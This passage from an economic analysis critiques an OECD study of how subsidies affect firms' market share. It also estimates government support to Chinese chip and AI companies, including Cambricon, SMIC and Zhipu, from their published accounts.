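All six estimates are positive and statistically significant, but three, including both from the instrument, are significant only at the lenient 10% level. The OECD quotes a range of 0.04 to 0.13 points, which matches the first two rows of the last column. These effects are small, but the median annual change in market share is also only about 0.13 points.

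The direction of the result is reasonably robust, but its size is much less so. When the OECD dropped solar panels, the most heavily subsidised industry, the instrumental-variable estimate halved from 0.149 to 0.074 and was no longer statistically significant. The reweighting estimate fell only from 0.030 to 0.023 and remained significant.

Individual types of subsidy mostly show no significant effect. With the instrument, the estimates are 0.055 for tax concessions, −0.130 for grants and 0.252 for cheap loans, none statistically distinguishable from zero. The OECD notes that the data differ between types, which makes significant results harder to find, and that several kinds of support may have more effect together than separately. Both explanations are plausible. But the lack of a precise estimate for cheap loans alone matters, because they make up most of the measured support for Chinese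 firms.

The OECD found that total subsidies had no significant effect on profitability or on investment relative to a firm's existing plant and equipment. Their effect on productivity was negative when estimated with the instrument and insignificant when estimated with reweighting. By contrast, several estimates for tax concessions showed gains in investment, productivity and profitability. The OECD also tested for an effect on research spending, but didn't publish the results because they varied so much between methods.

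In a blog post summarising the study, Millot, Rawdanowicz and colleagues (2025) suggest that subsidised firms use the money to cover part of their operating costs and lower their prices. That would explain how they gain market share without becoming more productive or more profitable. But the OECD reached this explanation by elimination, because it has no data on the prices individual firms charge. The lack of price data also weakens the productivity result. If a subsidised firm makes 10% more panels with the same workers and machines but sells them for 10% less, its revenue hardly changes, and it can look no more productive.

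### How the OECD gets from a coefficient to 59%

Suppose a firm's subsidy intensity is 1.5 percentage points above its competitors' average and each extra point raises its market share by 0.1 points. The predicted gain is 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 points. If the firm actually gained 0.25 points, subsidies "explain" 0.15 ÷ 0.25, or 60%, of the gain.

The percentage can take odd values for a single company. If the same firm had gained only 0.10 points, subsidies would explain 150% of its gain, and if it had lost share, the percentage would be negative. The OECD therefore considers the calculation most meaningful for groups of firms, and the 59% doesn't show how much of a particular Chinese company's growth came from subsidies.

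The two headline percentages also cover different groups of firms. According to the OECD's explanation of the calculation, the 59% is for firms based in China, apparently including those that lost market share, while the 22% is for firms from anywhere that gained it. Leaving out the losers can greatly lower the percentage. Suppose two Chinese firms receive the same subsidies, which are predicted to raise each firm's market share by 0.15 points. One gains 0.7 points and the other loses 0.2. Together they gained 0.5 points, and subsidies explain 0.3 of that, or 60%. For the winner alone, subsidies explain 0.15 ÷ 0.7, or 21%. Some of the gap between 59% and 22% may therefore come from the choice of groups, although Chinese firms' higher subsidies would also widen it. The OECD press release, which describes the share as "rising to 60% for Chinese firms", does not mention that the groups differ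 in this way.

A bigger difficulty is that the OECD's explanation doesn't identify the coefficient used. According to Li, the 59% uses an estimate from the instrument. If so, and if the OECD used the 0.149 in the table, the reweighting estimate would give about 12% and the ordinary regression about 5%. If the OECD instead used the reweighting estimate, the instrument would imply that subsidies explain almost 300% of Chinese firms' gains. The instrument and the reweighting both indicate that subsidies help, but they can't both support a figure near 60%.

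The instrument's estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 0.077 and a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.30. Subsidies could therefore explain anywhere from roughly none of the market share gain to more than all of it. The OECD should have published that range with its 59% figure.

The 59% calculation also applies the regression's coefficient to lasting differences in subsidies between Chinese firms and their competitors, which the regression largely leaves out. Because every firm has its own baseline, the regression measures what happens when a company's subsidies rise above their usual level. A Chinese firm that received subsidies worth 3% of revenue every year and gained share steadily would contribute almost nothing to the estimate. When the OECD removed the firm baselines, so that lasting differences counted, the instrument's estimate fell from 0.149 to 0.025, which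 would reduce the 59% to about 10%. The reweighting estimate rose from 0.030 to 0.041. Neither version is clearly right, since without baselines the effects of good management or political connections can be mistaken for effects of subsidies.

China's commerce ministry attributes Chinese firms' success to economies of scale, production efficiency and technological upgrading, according to Xinhua. The remaining 41% is what the calculation leaves over, not an estimate of these advantages. Subsidies and these advantages also overlap as explanations. A grant can pay for a factory large enough to lower the cost of each unit, and the extra sales would then come from both the subsidy and the scale.

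### State favour, protection and the home market

The instrument works only if subsidies from two years ago affect today's change in market share solely through today's subsidies. The OECD calls it "probably an imperfect instrument", because older subsidies may still have an effect. For example, a chipmaker might use a 2018 grant to build a factory that opens in 2020. This is a fairly mild problem, since the estimate would still reflect an effect of subsidies, though it would get the timing and size wrong.

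Lasting state favour is a more serious problem. Suppose a province decides in 2015 to make a local train builder its champion. It gives the company grants every year, buys its trains and keeps foreign competitors out of its tenders. The company's subsidies in 2018 predict its subsidies in 2020, and its market share grows, but the growth may come from the protected orders. The instrument can't separate the effect of the grants from the effect of those orders.

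The OECD study partly addresses this problem. Its firm baselines remove any favour that stays constant over the whole period, and its reweighting accounts for state ownership, but neither removes favour that begins or grows partway through, as in the train builder's case. The study's general equation also includes a separate effect for Chinese firms in each industry and year, which would absorb a national programme that helped all Chinese firms in an industry. But the published market share results list only firm and year effects.

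Home-market growth can produce the same pattern without any favouritism. Suppose a Chinese firm sells only in China, where it has half of a $20 billion market, and the rest of the world buys $80 billion of the same product. Its global share is 10%. If the Chinese market doubles and the firm keeps half of it while still selling only in China, its sales rise to $20 billion out of $120 billion, or almost 17% of the global market.

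The OECD finds that Chinese firms made most of their market share gains at home, except in solar panels, ships, chips and, to a lesser extent, telecom equipment. It accepts that barriers to foreign companies may have helped. Competitors' subsidies seem to hurt Chinese firms less than other firms, as one would expect in a protected market. The OECD would like to study home and foreign market shares separately, but it lacks figures for total sales of each product in each country. The South China Morning Post was mistaken to report that subsidies were the main driver of Chinese firms' "overseas expansion", because the estimate covers sales everywhere and most of the gains were domestic.

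### Problems with the subsidy variable

The study compares subsidies to a whole corporate group with its market share in one product. If a group makes both phones and chips, and a city pays for a new phone factory, its measured subsidies rise but its chip sales may not. The OECD acknowledges this inconsistency but argues that money is largely fungible, since a company that receives a grant for phones can spend more of its own cash on chips. This argument is fair for a cash grant but less convincing for a tax break that the company earns only by building a particular factory. Random mismatches like this usually push an estimate towards zero, so subsidies may look less effective than they are.

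Li objects that the variable includes the benefit of cheap loans, and so depends on the base rate the OECD uses for China. Overstating that benefit by a constant amount would have little effect on the regression, because the firm baselines would absorb most of it. It matters more in the second step, where the OECD multiplies the coefficient by the size of the gap. In the earlier example, if 0.8 points of the firm's 1.5-point advantage came from an inflated loan estimate, the true advantage would be 0.7 points. The predicted gain would fall to 0.07 points, and subsidies would explain 28% of the firm's growth instead of 60%. The 59% estimate could change by more or less than this, because a different base rate would also change the coefficient.

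On the other hand, the study would understate the effect of government support if Chinese firms were also helped by support that MAGIC omits or by subsidies to their suppliers, such as those that make steel cheaper for shipbuilders. I think the study is decent evidence that subsidies raise market share somewhat, but poor evidence of what percentage of Chinese firms' gains they explain.

### Studies of Chinese companies' grants

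Research that doesn't use MAGIC supports the OECD's finding on productivity more directly than its finding on market share. *Picking Winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022) examines the grants that companies listed in China have had to disclose since 2007. The total rose from $4 billion that year to $29 billion in 2018. Less productive companies tended to receive more, and their productivity then grew more slowly. Even grants for research or new equipment showed no positive effect on productivity, although grants were associated with higher employment.

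These results don't depend on an interest rate, because the data exclude loans. But the paper doesn't test for effects on market share, and its authors call the analysis largely descriptive. A province that gives grants to struggling employers to prevent layoffs would produce much the same pattern, even if the grants had no effect on productivity.

Other work on China is more mixed. The OECD's literature review cites a 2015 paper by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, who found that Chinese industrial policy raised productivity growth between 1998 and 2007 when it supported competitive industries. *Picking Winners?* describes two sets of studies of Innofund, a Chinese government fund for small technology firms, that reached conflicting conclusions. Researchers who matched recipients with similar companies found that recipients had more patents, more exports and higher productivity. Others used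 the fund's internal records to compare firms just above and just below a funding cutoff, and found no benefit for patents, survival or venture funding. The second method is generally more convincing, because firms close to the cutoff on either side are likely to be very similar.

*Picking winners in China* reports that subsidies encouraged innovation in higher-technology industries but reduced the firms' economic performance. This finding may be more relevant to technology companies. Subsidies can also affect companies that don't receive them. Görg and co-authors found that unsubsidised Chinese firms generally had slower productivity growth in clusters where other firms received subsidies.

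Subsidised firms outside China have also grown without becoming more productive. In a 2024 International Monetary Fund paper that the OECD also reviews, Luis Brandão-Marques and Hasan Toprak found that state aid in several EU countries raised listed companies' revenue and employment but not their investment or labour productivity.

### Shipbuilding

The best independent evidence on market share comes from shipbuilding. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2024), in *Industrial Policy*, modelled how shipyards in China, Japan and South Korea decide whether to open, expand, build ships or close in a world market. They used data on individual yards from 1998 to 2014 and inferred subsidies from the yards' behaviour instead of their accounts. After 2006, Chinese yards built more ships than their estimated costs would justify, by an amount consistent with a 13% to 20% cut in the cost of each ship.

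In the model, Chinese support totaled an estimated $91 billion between 2006 and 2013. Help for new shipyards, such as cheap coastal land, made up 69% of it, and the rest supported production and investment. This support raised China's share of the world market by more than 40%, and 70% of the extra output replaced ships that competitors would have built. The support was a poor investment for China because each dollar added only 18 cents to shipyards' lifetime profits.

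This study avoids two of the objections to the OECD's work. It doesn't use the Loan Prime Rate, and foreign buyers took more than 80% of the ships built in China, so protection of the home market can't explain much of the growth. Its weakness is that the researchers infer the subsidies from a model. If Chinese yards cut costs after 2006 for some other reason, such as better management, the researchers could mistake the saving for a subsidy. Subsidies were also unusually powerful in shipbuilding, where many yards made similar ships and about half of the help for new yards went to inefficient ones.

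### Newer work on steel

The OECD's *Subsidies and market share in the global steel industry* (2026) reports that grants and cheap loans helped steelmakers gain market share even when they were less productive and financially weaker than their competitors. The study also uses MAGIC data, for 2006 to 2022, so it isn't an independent check on the larger study. The dispute over the base rate also affects steel more than most industries.

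The OECD's *Steel Outlook* (2026) divided the records into four groups by the size of grants and cheap loans relative to the firm's assets. Firms with higher profits and less debt tended to gain market share when they were lightly subsidised, but this link was much weaker among heavily subsidised firms. However, the comparison can't separate the effect of subsidies from that of location. In 2024, the median Chinese steelmaker received about 15 times as much in subsidies, relative to assets, as the median steelmaker elsewhere. The most heavily subsidised group therefore probably contains many Chinese firms, whose home market grew quickly for much of the period.

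The same publication gives an example of how a subsidy can raise sales without improving a company. Yunhe County in Zhejiang province offers steelmakers a grant of up to 2.3% of annual sales, with a bonus for each tonne they produce above an agreed level. With the grant, a steelmaker could profit from an extra sale that would otherwise lose 1%.

### What the studies cover of chips and AI

None of this research measures the effect of subsidies on AI model developers or cloud companies. Studies of public contracts with Chinese AI firms are more relevant, but contracts are a different kind of support from subsidies.

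The OECD study includes chips but gives no separate estimate for them. When the OECD dropped chip companies from the sample, the instrument's estimate rose from 0.149 to 0.228. This suggests that subsidies raised market share less in chips than in other industries, although both estimates are so imprecise that the difference could be chance. There is good economic reason to expect a smaller effect in chips because, as the OECD notes, a lower price wins more customers when products are interchangeable, as solar panels are, than when they differ as much as advanced chips do. A company training AI models may not switch to a processor that costs 10% less if it is slower or won't run existing software.

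Telecom equipment is one of the industries in which Chinese firms gained most, but the database includes at most ten telecom equipment companies, too few for a reliable separate estimate. The OECD's literature review also cites a 2024 model of the chip industry by Pinelopi Goldberg and colleagues, who found that most large chip-producing economies supported their manufacturers, with the largest estimates for Japan, Malaysia and Singapore. This finding does not show how much the support raised the manufacturers' market share.

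## What the accounts of AI and chip companies disclose

Some companies that design AI chips or train AI models publish their accounts, so outsiders can estimate their subsidies without the OECD's confidential records. The estimates vary widely depending on which entries outsiders count as subsidies and what they divide the total by.

### Cambricon's grants

Cambricon is a Beijing company that designs AI chips and pays other firms to manufacture them. Its revenue rose by 453% in 2025, to 6.5 billion yuan, and it made its first annual profit. Cambricon's *2025年年度报告* (its 2025 annual report) contains five different figures for government grants (政府补助), in millions of yuan:

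| Entry in the accounts | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants within "other income" | 217.2 | 263.0 |
| Grants in the table of non-recurring items | 217.0 | 263.0 |
| All grants that affected profit | 217.4 | 265.7 |
| Cash received as grants | 461.6 | 57.4 |
| Deferred income at the end of the year | 467.2 | 258.9 |

The five figures for 2025 mostly describe the same money at different stages, so adding them would give 1.1 billion yuan, about four times the correct amount. The table of non-recurring items repeats the grants from other income so that investors can see what the company earned without them. The third figure also includes 2.7 million yuan that the government paid towards the interest on a loan.

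Cambricon began 2025 with 467.2 million yuan of deferred income, which is grant money it had received but not yet counted as income. During the year it received another 57.4 million, of which it counted 4.5 million as income at once and deferred 52.9 million. It also moved 258.5 million from deferred income to other income and used 2.7 million to offset interest, which left 258.9 million deferred at the end of the year. Its grant income for 2025 was therefore 263.0 million, the sum of the 258.5 million and the 4.5 million.

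At least three quarters of the grant income Cambricon reported in 2025 therefore came from money it had received in earlier years. Grants fell by 88% in 2025 on a cash basis but rose by 21% on an income basis, so either a fall or a rise in state support could be reported accurately. The choice of basis matters much less over the two years together, when cash grants came to 6.8% of revenue and grant income to 6.3%. Averaging over several years is a good remedy, though it would work less well for a company whose grants pay for factories that last a decade or more.

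The table of non-recurring items gives three years of figures in one place, but it can leave grants out. Chinese rules exclude from the table grants that are closely tied to a company's normal business, follow a fixed standard and have a lasting effect on its profits. At Cambricon, the exclusion made almost no difference in 2024 and none in 2025. It could matter a great deal at a company that receives a fixed subsidy for every unit it sells.

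Using the whole of "other income" would instead overstate the subsidies that MAGIC measures. The 2025 total of 307.2 million yuan included 42.1 million from a value-added tax concession that lets chip companies deduct an extra 15% of the tax they pay on their purchases. This is government support, but the only tax concessions MAGIC counts are those on corporate income tax.

### What a 453% rise in revenue does to the ratio

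The next table takes its grant figures from the table of non-recurring items. For research spending, it uses the figure that Cambricon compares with its revenue. In 2024 and 2025, that research figure excluded share-based pay.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants, million yuan | 141.0 | 217.0 | 263.0 |
| Revenue, million yuan | 709.4 | 1,174.5 | 6,497.2 |
| Grants as a share of revenue | 19.9% | 18.5% | 4.0% |
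| Grants as a share of research spending | 12.6% | 20.2% | 22.5% |

Grants fell from 18.5% of revenue to 4.0% in a single year even though they grew. The new ratio is the old one multiplied by the growth in grants and divided by the growth in revenue:

18.5% × 1.21 ÷ 5.53 = 4.0%

The ratio would have been 3.3% if the grants had stayed at 217.0 million yuan, and 6.7% if they had doubled. The government would have had to provide 1.2 billion yuan to keep it at 18.5%. Almost all of the fall therefore reflects customers buying more chips rather than a withdrawal of state support.

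The lower ratio still helps show how much Cambricon depends on grants. Without them, its 2024 net loss of 457 million yuan would have been about 674 million. In 2025 it would have made a profit of roughly 1.8 billion yuan even without grants. But earlier grants may have helped pay for the chips it sold in 2025, which that year's ratio can't reflect.

The figure for the whole period also depends on the averaging method. The simple average of the three annual ratios is 14.1%. Dividing total grants by total revenue gives 7.4%, which is lower because 2025 accounts for more than three quarters of the revenue.

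### Cambricon's tax and interest

A full estimate by the OECD's method must also include the tax saving. Cambricon's parent company and its main Shanghai subsidiary pay corporate income tax at 15% instead of the standard 25% because they qualify as high-technology enterprises. In 2025 the group earned 2,059 million yuan before tax, but its income tax expense was 0.9 million yuan.

At 25%, the tax on that profit would have been 515 million yuan. Treating the whole difference between that and the actual tax as a subsidy would add 7.9% of revenue to the estimate. But Cambricon also discloses why its tax was almost nothing rather than 15% of its profit, or 308.9 million yuan. Losses from earlier years cut the bill by 197.7 million, and an extra deduction for research cut it by 124.2 million. Smaller items added about 14 million. The OECD doesn't normally count the use of past losses as government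 support, so the research deduction is the main concession among these items.

The deduction saved Cambricon 124.2 million yuan in tax at its own rate of 15%. Without either the deduction or the reduced rate, the company would have paid 207 million yuan in tax on the same income. The saving can therefore reasonably be put at 1.9% or 3.2% of revenue, depending on which rate is used. It could be smaller if Cambricon had more old losses available, because it could have used those instead of the deduction and paid the tax in a later year.

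Adding the tax saving to all the grants brings Cambricon's 2025 total to between 6.0% and 7.3% of revenue. In 2024 the company made a loss, so the tax concessions had little immediate value and the total stayed near 18.5%. Counting the tax saving therefore makes the fall between the two years less steep.

Cambricon's loan shows how interest subsidies can be counted twice. The company had borrowed 100 million yuan from a bank and repaid it during 2025. Interest on the loan that year came to 2,729,722 yuan, exactly the amount of the government's interest subsidy, so the state appears to have paid all of it. Cambricon deducted the subsidy from its interest costs, as the accounting rules allow. Anyone who estimated the loan's benefit from the resulting interest rate of zero, and also used the total of 265.7 million yuan for grants, would count the subsidy twice. The error would be only 0.04%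 of Cambricon's revenue, but it would be much larger at a steelmaker with 100 billion yuan of debt.

Cambricon relies far more on selling shares than on borrowing. It raised almost 4 billion yuan by selling new shares in October 2025, about 15 times its grant income for the year. If any of the buyers were state investors who paid more than a private investor would have, the benefit would not appear in its grants or in MAGIC.

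The notes on grants also contain much less detail than a trade investigator would want. They divide the money into grants for assets and grants for expenses, without naming the projects or the agencies that paid. Money can also be reclassified later. When some projects ended in 2025, Cambricon moved about 20 million yuan from expenses to assets to match how it had spent the money. The company also states that it has withheld some information that could harm its business, as stock exchange rules allow.

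### SMIC and the OECD's figure for Chinese chipmakers

SMIC reported subsidies of nearly 5% of revenue in 2018 and 2.3% in 2025, according to Zhu and Guo. The OECD put subsidies to Chinese chip companies at nearly 10% of revenue in 2021 and 2022. These figures measure different things, so they do not contradict each other.

SMIC's ratio covers only the subsidies reported in its accounts, while the OECD also counts tax concessions and cheap loans. At Cambricon in 2025, grants made up about two thirds of total support, using the lower estimate of the tax saving. If the share were the same at SMIC, grants of 5% of revenue would correspond to total support of about 7.5% of revenue. The share could easily be different at SMIC, because a manufacturer has more equipment and debt than a design company like Cambricon.

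Neither 2018 nor 2025 falls in the period of the OECD's peak figure, and chip sales can change quickly enough to move the ratio by several points. SMIC also builds factories, so its grant income may lag well behind the grant cash it receives during periods of heavy construction.

The rest of the difference may come from other companies. Suppose SMIC made up 40% of the revenue of the Chinese chipmakers in the sample and received support worth 5% of its revenue. The others would then need support averaging 13.3% of their revenue for the group to reach 10%. That is high but not implausible, given that Cambricon's grants alone came to almost 20% of its revenue in 2023. It would also fit the OECD's finding that smaller companies tend to receive more relative to their sales.

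SMIC's accounts therefore don't refute the OECD's figure, but they can't confirm it without the OECD's confidential company records.

### Zhipu's grants

Zhipu trains the GLM family of language models, sells access to them online and installs them on customers' own computers. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 under its legal name, Knowledge Atlas Technology. Its accounts are a rare source of information on a model developer's subsidies. Amounts below are in millions of yuan.

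| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants that reduced expenses | 2.9 | 11.2 | 36.3 |
| Revenue | 57.4 | 124.5 | 312.4 |
| Research and development | 84.4 | 528.9 | 2,195.4 |
| Net loss | 143.7 | 788.0 | 2,958.0 |
| Grants as a share of revenue | 5.1% | 9.0% | 11.6% |
| Grants as a share of research | 3.4% | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| Grants as a share of net loss | 2.0% | 1.4% | 1.2% |

Over two years, Zhipu's subsidies more than doubled relative to revenue but halved relative to research spending. The grants grew faster than revenue, but research spending grew much faster than the grants.

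Zhipu's grants are harder to find than Cambricon's. Zhipu deducts them from the expenses they help pay for, so they don't appear in its other income, which consisted mainly of bank interest and gains or losses on selling equipment. A researcher who looked for grants only under other income at both companies would wrongly conclude that Zhipu received none. The grants were mostly for AI research projects, and some were conditional on Zhipu completing the project.

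Zhipu also defers grants until it incurs the related expenses. Its new grants in each period can be estimated by adding the change in its deferred income to the amount it used up. In 2024, the balance rose from 29.7 million to 34.8 million yuan while Zhipu used up 36.3 million, so new grants must have come to about 41.3 million.

| Million yuan | 2023 | 2024 | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 |
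|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred income at the end | 29.7 | 34.8 | 36.2 | 180.1 |
| Grants used during the period | 11.2 | 36.3 | 5.7 | 0 or more |
| Estimated new grants | 30.6 | 41.3 | 7.2 | At least 143.9 |
| New grants as a share of revenue | 24.6% | 13.2% | 3.7% | At least 27.0% |

Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* shows that Zhipu's deferred income rose fivefold during the year, with almost all of the increase in the second half. If the balance still consists entirely of grants, as it did before the listing, Zhipu obtained at least 151 million yuan in grants in 2025. That is about 21% of its revenue for the year and more than twice the new grants of the previous two years combined. In the first half of 2025, the grants Zhipu used equaled only 3.0% of its revenue, which had suggested that it was operating almost without subsidies.

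The money still equalled less than 5% of Zhipu's research and development costs of 3.18 billion yuan in 2025, and about 3% of its net loss of 4.72 billion yuan. Investors paid for most of the development of its models.

Later accounts will include the deferred grants as Zhipu uses them, and how large they look will depend on its sales. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* reports revenue of 953.9 million yuan, five times that of the same months of 2025. If Zhipu used the 180.1 million yuan evenly over three years, each half-year's share would be 30 million yuan, equal to 3.1% of revenue in the first half of 2026 and 15.7% in the first half of 2025.

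### Zhipu's loans and computing bill

According to its accounts, Zhipu borrowed from banks at 2.65% in 2024 and at about 2.1% to 2.2% between July and October 2025, without offering security or a guarantee. These rates are low for a company that was losing billions of yuan. But investors who bought its convertible bonds in 2024 and 2025 could earn up to 8% a year, even though they also had the right to exchange the bonds for a stake in the company.

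The OECD's formula gives a rough estimate of what the low-interest loans might save Zhipu. The company's borrowings rose from 137.2 million yuan at the end of 2024 to 689.5 million at the end of 2025, an average of 413 million. The estimate assumes that Zhipu paid 2.2% interest on all its borrowings and that a private bank would have added two percentage points to the base rate for risk. With a base rate of 3.0%, the Loan Prime Rate in March 2026, the benchmark would be 5.0% and the saving 11.6 million yuan, or 1.6% of revenue. With a base rate of 1.5%, closer to a government bond yield, the saving would be 5.4 million yuan, or 0.7% of revenue. The choice of base rate, which is disputed, can therefore change the estimate by almost a percentage point of revenue, even for a developer with modest debts.

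A private bank might also have accepted a low rate. Knowledge Atlas Technology had 2.26 billion yuan in cash at the end of 2025, more than three times its borrowings. Its liabilities exceeded its assets by 8.1 billion yuan, but 10.1 billion of the liabilities were claims by investors that turned into shares when the company listed. The loans may therefore have been safer than its losses suggest, and the low rates alone are weak evidence of a subsidy. The banks had promised the company another 5.2 billion yuan, about seven times its annual revenue, that it hadn't yet borrowed. The interest rate will matter much more if it borrows this money.

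A large subsidy could most easily go unnoticed if it were for computing power. Zhipu spent 1.55 billion yuan on outside computing services for research in 2024, 71% of its research costs. Chinese local governments offer compute vouchers, which cover part of a company's bill for AI computing power. Zhipu should treat such a payment as a grant if it receives the money itself. But if the government pays the data centre, which then charges Zhipu less, Zhipu's accounts will show only a smaller bill.

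A 10% discount of this kind would have saved Zhipu about 170 million yuan in 2024, since it would have paid 1.55 billion for services priced at 1.73 billion. That is almost five times the grants that reduced its expenses that year. Its accounts contain no evidence that it received such a discount. But Zhipu identifies its largest computing suppliers only by letters, with a city and a few details about each, so outsiders can't easily check whether any of them received subsidies to lower their prices.

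Sales to public bodies can also distort the ratio by adding government support to revenue. In 2024, Zhipu earned 58 million yuan, almost a fifth of its revenue, from public-service customers who had its models installed on their own computers. If a ministry paid more than a private customer would have, the accounts would record the extra money as revenue, and Zhipu's subsidy intensity would look lower even though government support had gone up.

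### How the denominator changes the ranking

The table below compares the grants that each company counted in its profit or loss.

| Grants as a share of | Cambricon, 2025 | SMIC, 2025 | Zhipu, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.0% | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Research spending | 22.5% | Not compared | 1.7% |
| Net profit or loss | 12.8% of profit | 22% of profit | 1.2% of loss |

Cambricon's subsidies were larger than SMIC's relative to revenue but smaller relative to profit, because Cambricon's profit was about 32% of its revenue in 2025, compared with roughly 10% for SMIC. Zhipu had the highest ratio of subsidies to revenue, but grants covered a far smaller share of its research spending than of Cambricon's. The figures for Zhipu and Cambricon are from different years, but using Cambricon's 2024 figures wouldn't narrow this gap much, since grants equalled 20.2% of its research spending that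 year.

Measuring grants as a share of revenue is the best way to compare these companies with the OECD's figures and to judge how far grants could help a company cut its prices. For a young model developer, measuring them as a share of research spending is usually more useful. Zhipu spent seven times its revenue on research in 2024, so a grant that is large relative to its revenue may barely affect how quickly it can build a new model.

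Grants as a share of a company's loss are a poor measure of how much it needs them, because the share rises as the loss shrinks. If a developer receives 50 million yuan every year and its loss shrinks from 1 billion yuan to 10 million, its grants rise from 5% of the loss to 500%, although it needs them less than before. It is more informative to compare grants with the loss the company would have made without them. By that measure, grants reduced Cambricon's loss in 2024 by about a third and Zhipu's by about 1%.

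### Companies that disclose less

MiniMax, another Chinese model developer listed in Hong Kong, is an obvious comparison for Zhipu. The comparison requires first checking whether MiniMax reports grants as income or deducts them from expenses, because ranking two companies by "other income" would be misleading if they treat grants differently.

Huawei has no listed shares but publishes annual accounts, which cover phones, telecom networks and cloud services as well as AI chips. A total of government grants to the whole group can show whether they matter to Huawei's finances, but not how much of the cost of an AI chip the government paid.

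DeepSeek and ByteDance, two of China's most important model developers, are private and don't publish accounts of this kind. A city may announce a grant to such a company, but the announcement covers only one award, and outsiders have no revenue or research spending to compare it with. They knew equally little about Zhipu's grants until it prepared to sell shares to the public. Companies that can raise enough money privately may never have to disclose their grants, so the companies with available figures are not a representative sample of Chinese AI developers.

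American accounts divide up government support differently. Companies must disclose grants and similar assistance, but savings from research tax credits appear in the income tax note, and sales to government agencies count as revenue. Readers of the documents for the 2026 listing of Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, therefore need to look in all three places. If they found no grants, the company could still have received other public support, and its grant total would be comparable with Zhipu's figure only if they treated tax concessions and government contracts the same way for both companies.

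The final table gives the available grant figures, in millions of yuan. For SMIC it gives only the ratios from Zhu and Guo.

| Company | Year | Grants | Revenue | Ratio | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambricon | 2023 | 141.0 | 709.4 | 19.9% | Some recurring grants, if it received any |
| Cambricon | 2024 | 217.0 | 1,174.5 | 18.5% | Most of the 461.6 million received in cash that year |
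| Cambricon | 2025 | 263.0 | 6,497.2 | 4.0% | A tax saving of 124 to 207 million |
| SMIC | 2018 | – | – | Nearly 5% | Tax concessions and cheap loans |
| SMIC | 2025 | – | – | 2.3% | Tax concessions and cheap loans |
| Zhipu | 2022 | 2.9 | 57.4 | 5.1% | Grants deferred to later years |
| Zhipu | 2023 | 11.2 | 124.5 | 9.0% | Grants deferred to later years |
| Zhipu | 2024 | 36.3 | 312.4 | 11.6% | Any discount on computing paid for by a government |
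| Zhipu | 2025, new grants | At least 151 | 724.3 | At least 21% | Any benefit from cheap loans or discounted computing |

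## Chinese state support that company accounts miss

The grants in company accounts may be only a small part of what the Chinese state provides. *China's SME Industrial Policy*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, accepts that the OECD's company-level method is relatively accurate but argues that it captures only "a small slice" of public investment. The argument is most plausible for AI, where governments buy companies' shares, pay part of their computing bills, discount their electricity and hire them as suppliers. Companies record each of these differently in their accounts.

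| Kind of support | Who pays | Who benefits | What the recipient's accounts show |
|---|---|---|---|
| State equity | National and local funds | Chipmakers and AI developers | New share capital, but not whether the price was generous |
| Compute vouchers | City and provincial governments | Companies that rent computing power | A grant, or just a smaller bill |
| Model vouchers | City and provincial governments | Companies that use AI models, and the developers | For the developer, ordinary sales |
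| Cheap electricity | Local governments or state utilities | Data centres and, indirectly, domestic chipmakers | A smaller electricity bill |
| Government contracts | Ministries, police forces and other public bodies | AI developers | Ordinary sales |

MAGIC would include a voucher only if a company it covers recorded one as a grant. It leaves out everything else in the table.

### State funds for chips and AI

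Equity accounts for the largest announced sums. China's national chip fund, the Big Fund, began in 2014 with 138.7 billion yuan. It raised another 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, according to ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. Its investments include SMIC, the memory maker YMTC and several suppliers of chipmaking equipment. In January 2025 the government set up a national AI fund with about 60 billion yuan. The Big Fund's third phase is an investor in the AI fund, so adding the two funds' totals would count some of the money twice.

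Provinces and cities run their own guidance funds. ChinaTalk reports that nearly a quarter of all guidance-fund capital went to AI-related firms between 2000 and 2023.

The announced size of a fund is a poor measure of how much support companies receive. Funds collect their capital over several years, may never invest all of it, and get shares in return for what they invest. Many also invest through other funds, called sub-funds. Matsumoto and colleagues write that governments generally limit their share of a sub-fund to 20–30%. One local fund, the Optics Valley Fund, can't hold more than 25% of a sub-fund or put more than 100 million yuan into it. If it put 100 million into a sub-fund of 400 million, reporting the whole 400 million as the fund's money would overstate its contribution fourfold. But the other investors may also be state-owned, because few private investors have joined guidance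 funds.

### How to estimate below-market equity

A state investor can help a company by paying too much for its shares. If a fund buys 100 million new shares at 12 yuan when the market price is 10, it invests 1.2 billion yuan and the benefit is 200 million. Most young AI developers are unlisted, so their shares have no market price to compare with. The OECD says the benefit to an unlisted company could be anything from zero to the whole investment.

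The state can also help by leaving its money in a company whose returns a private investor wouldn't accept. The basic calculation for one year is:

Below-market equity return = (return a private investor would require − return earned) × capital invested

One of the OECD's two benchmarks for the required return comes from a standard financial model, the capital asset pricing model:

Required return = risk-free rate + β × extra return that investors expect from shares in general

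Here β measures how strongly a company's shares move with the market. Suppose a state fund has 10 billion yuan in a chipmaker that earns a return of 2%. With a risk-free rate of 2%, a β of 1.5 and an expected extra return of 6% from the market, a private investor would require a return of 11%. The subsidy is the 9-point gap applied to 10 billion yuan, or 900 million yuan a year. If the OECD's other benchmark, the average return in the industry, is 7%, the subsidy is 500 million yuan. For a chipmaker with revenue of 15 billion yuan, the two estimates equal 6% and 3.3% of revenue.

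### What the OECD found in 2019

The OECD included this kind of support in its 2019 study of 21 chip companies, which together earned about two thirds of the industry's revenue. The companies received more than $50 billion in support of all kinds between 2014 and 2018. About a third went to Intel, Samsung and TSMC, but relative to revenue, the largest recipients were the four Chinese firms in the study (SMIC, Tsinghua Unigroup, Hua Hong and JCET) and the European company STMicroelectronics.

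The OECD estimated below-market equity at $5 billion to $15 billion for six companies in which governments held stakes. China provided 86% of it, or roughly $4 billion to $13 billion over five years. For two of the six companies, this support exceeded 30% of annual revenue. In MAGIC, grants, tax concessions and cheap loans to Chinese chip companies together peaked at nearly 10% of revenue, less than a third of that rate. Adding equity to MAGIC could therefore raise the Chinese chip figures considerably, although data on two companies from an earlier period aren't enough to estimate by how much.

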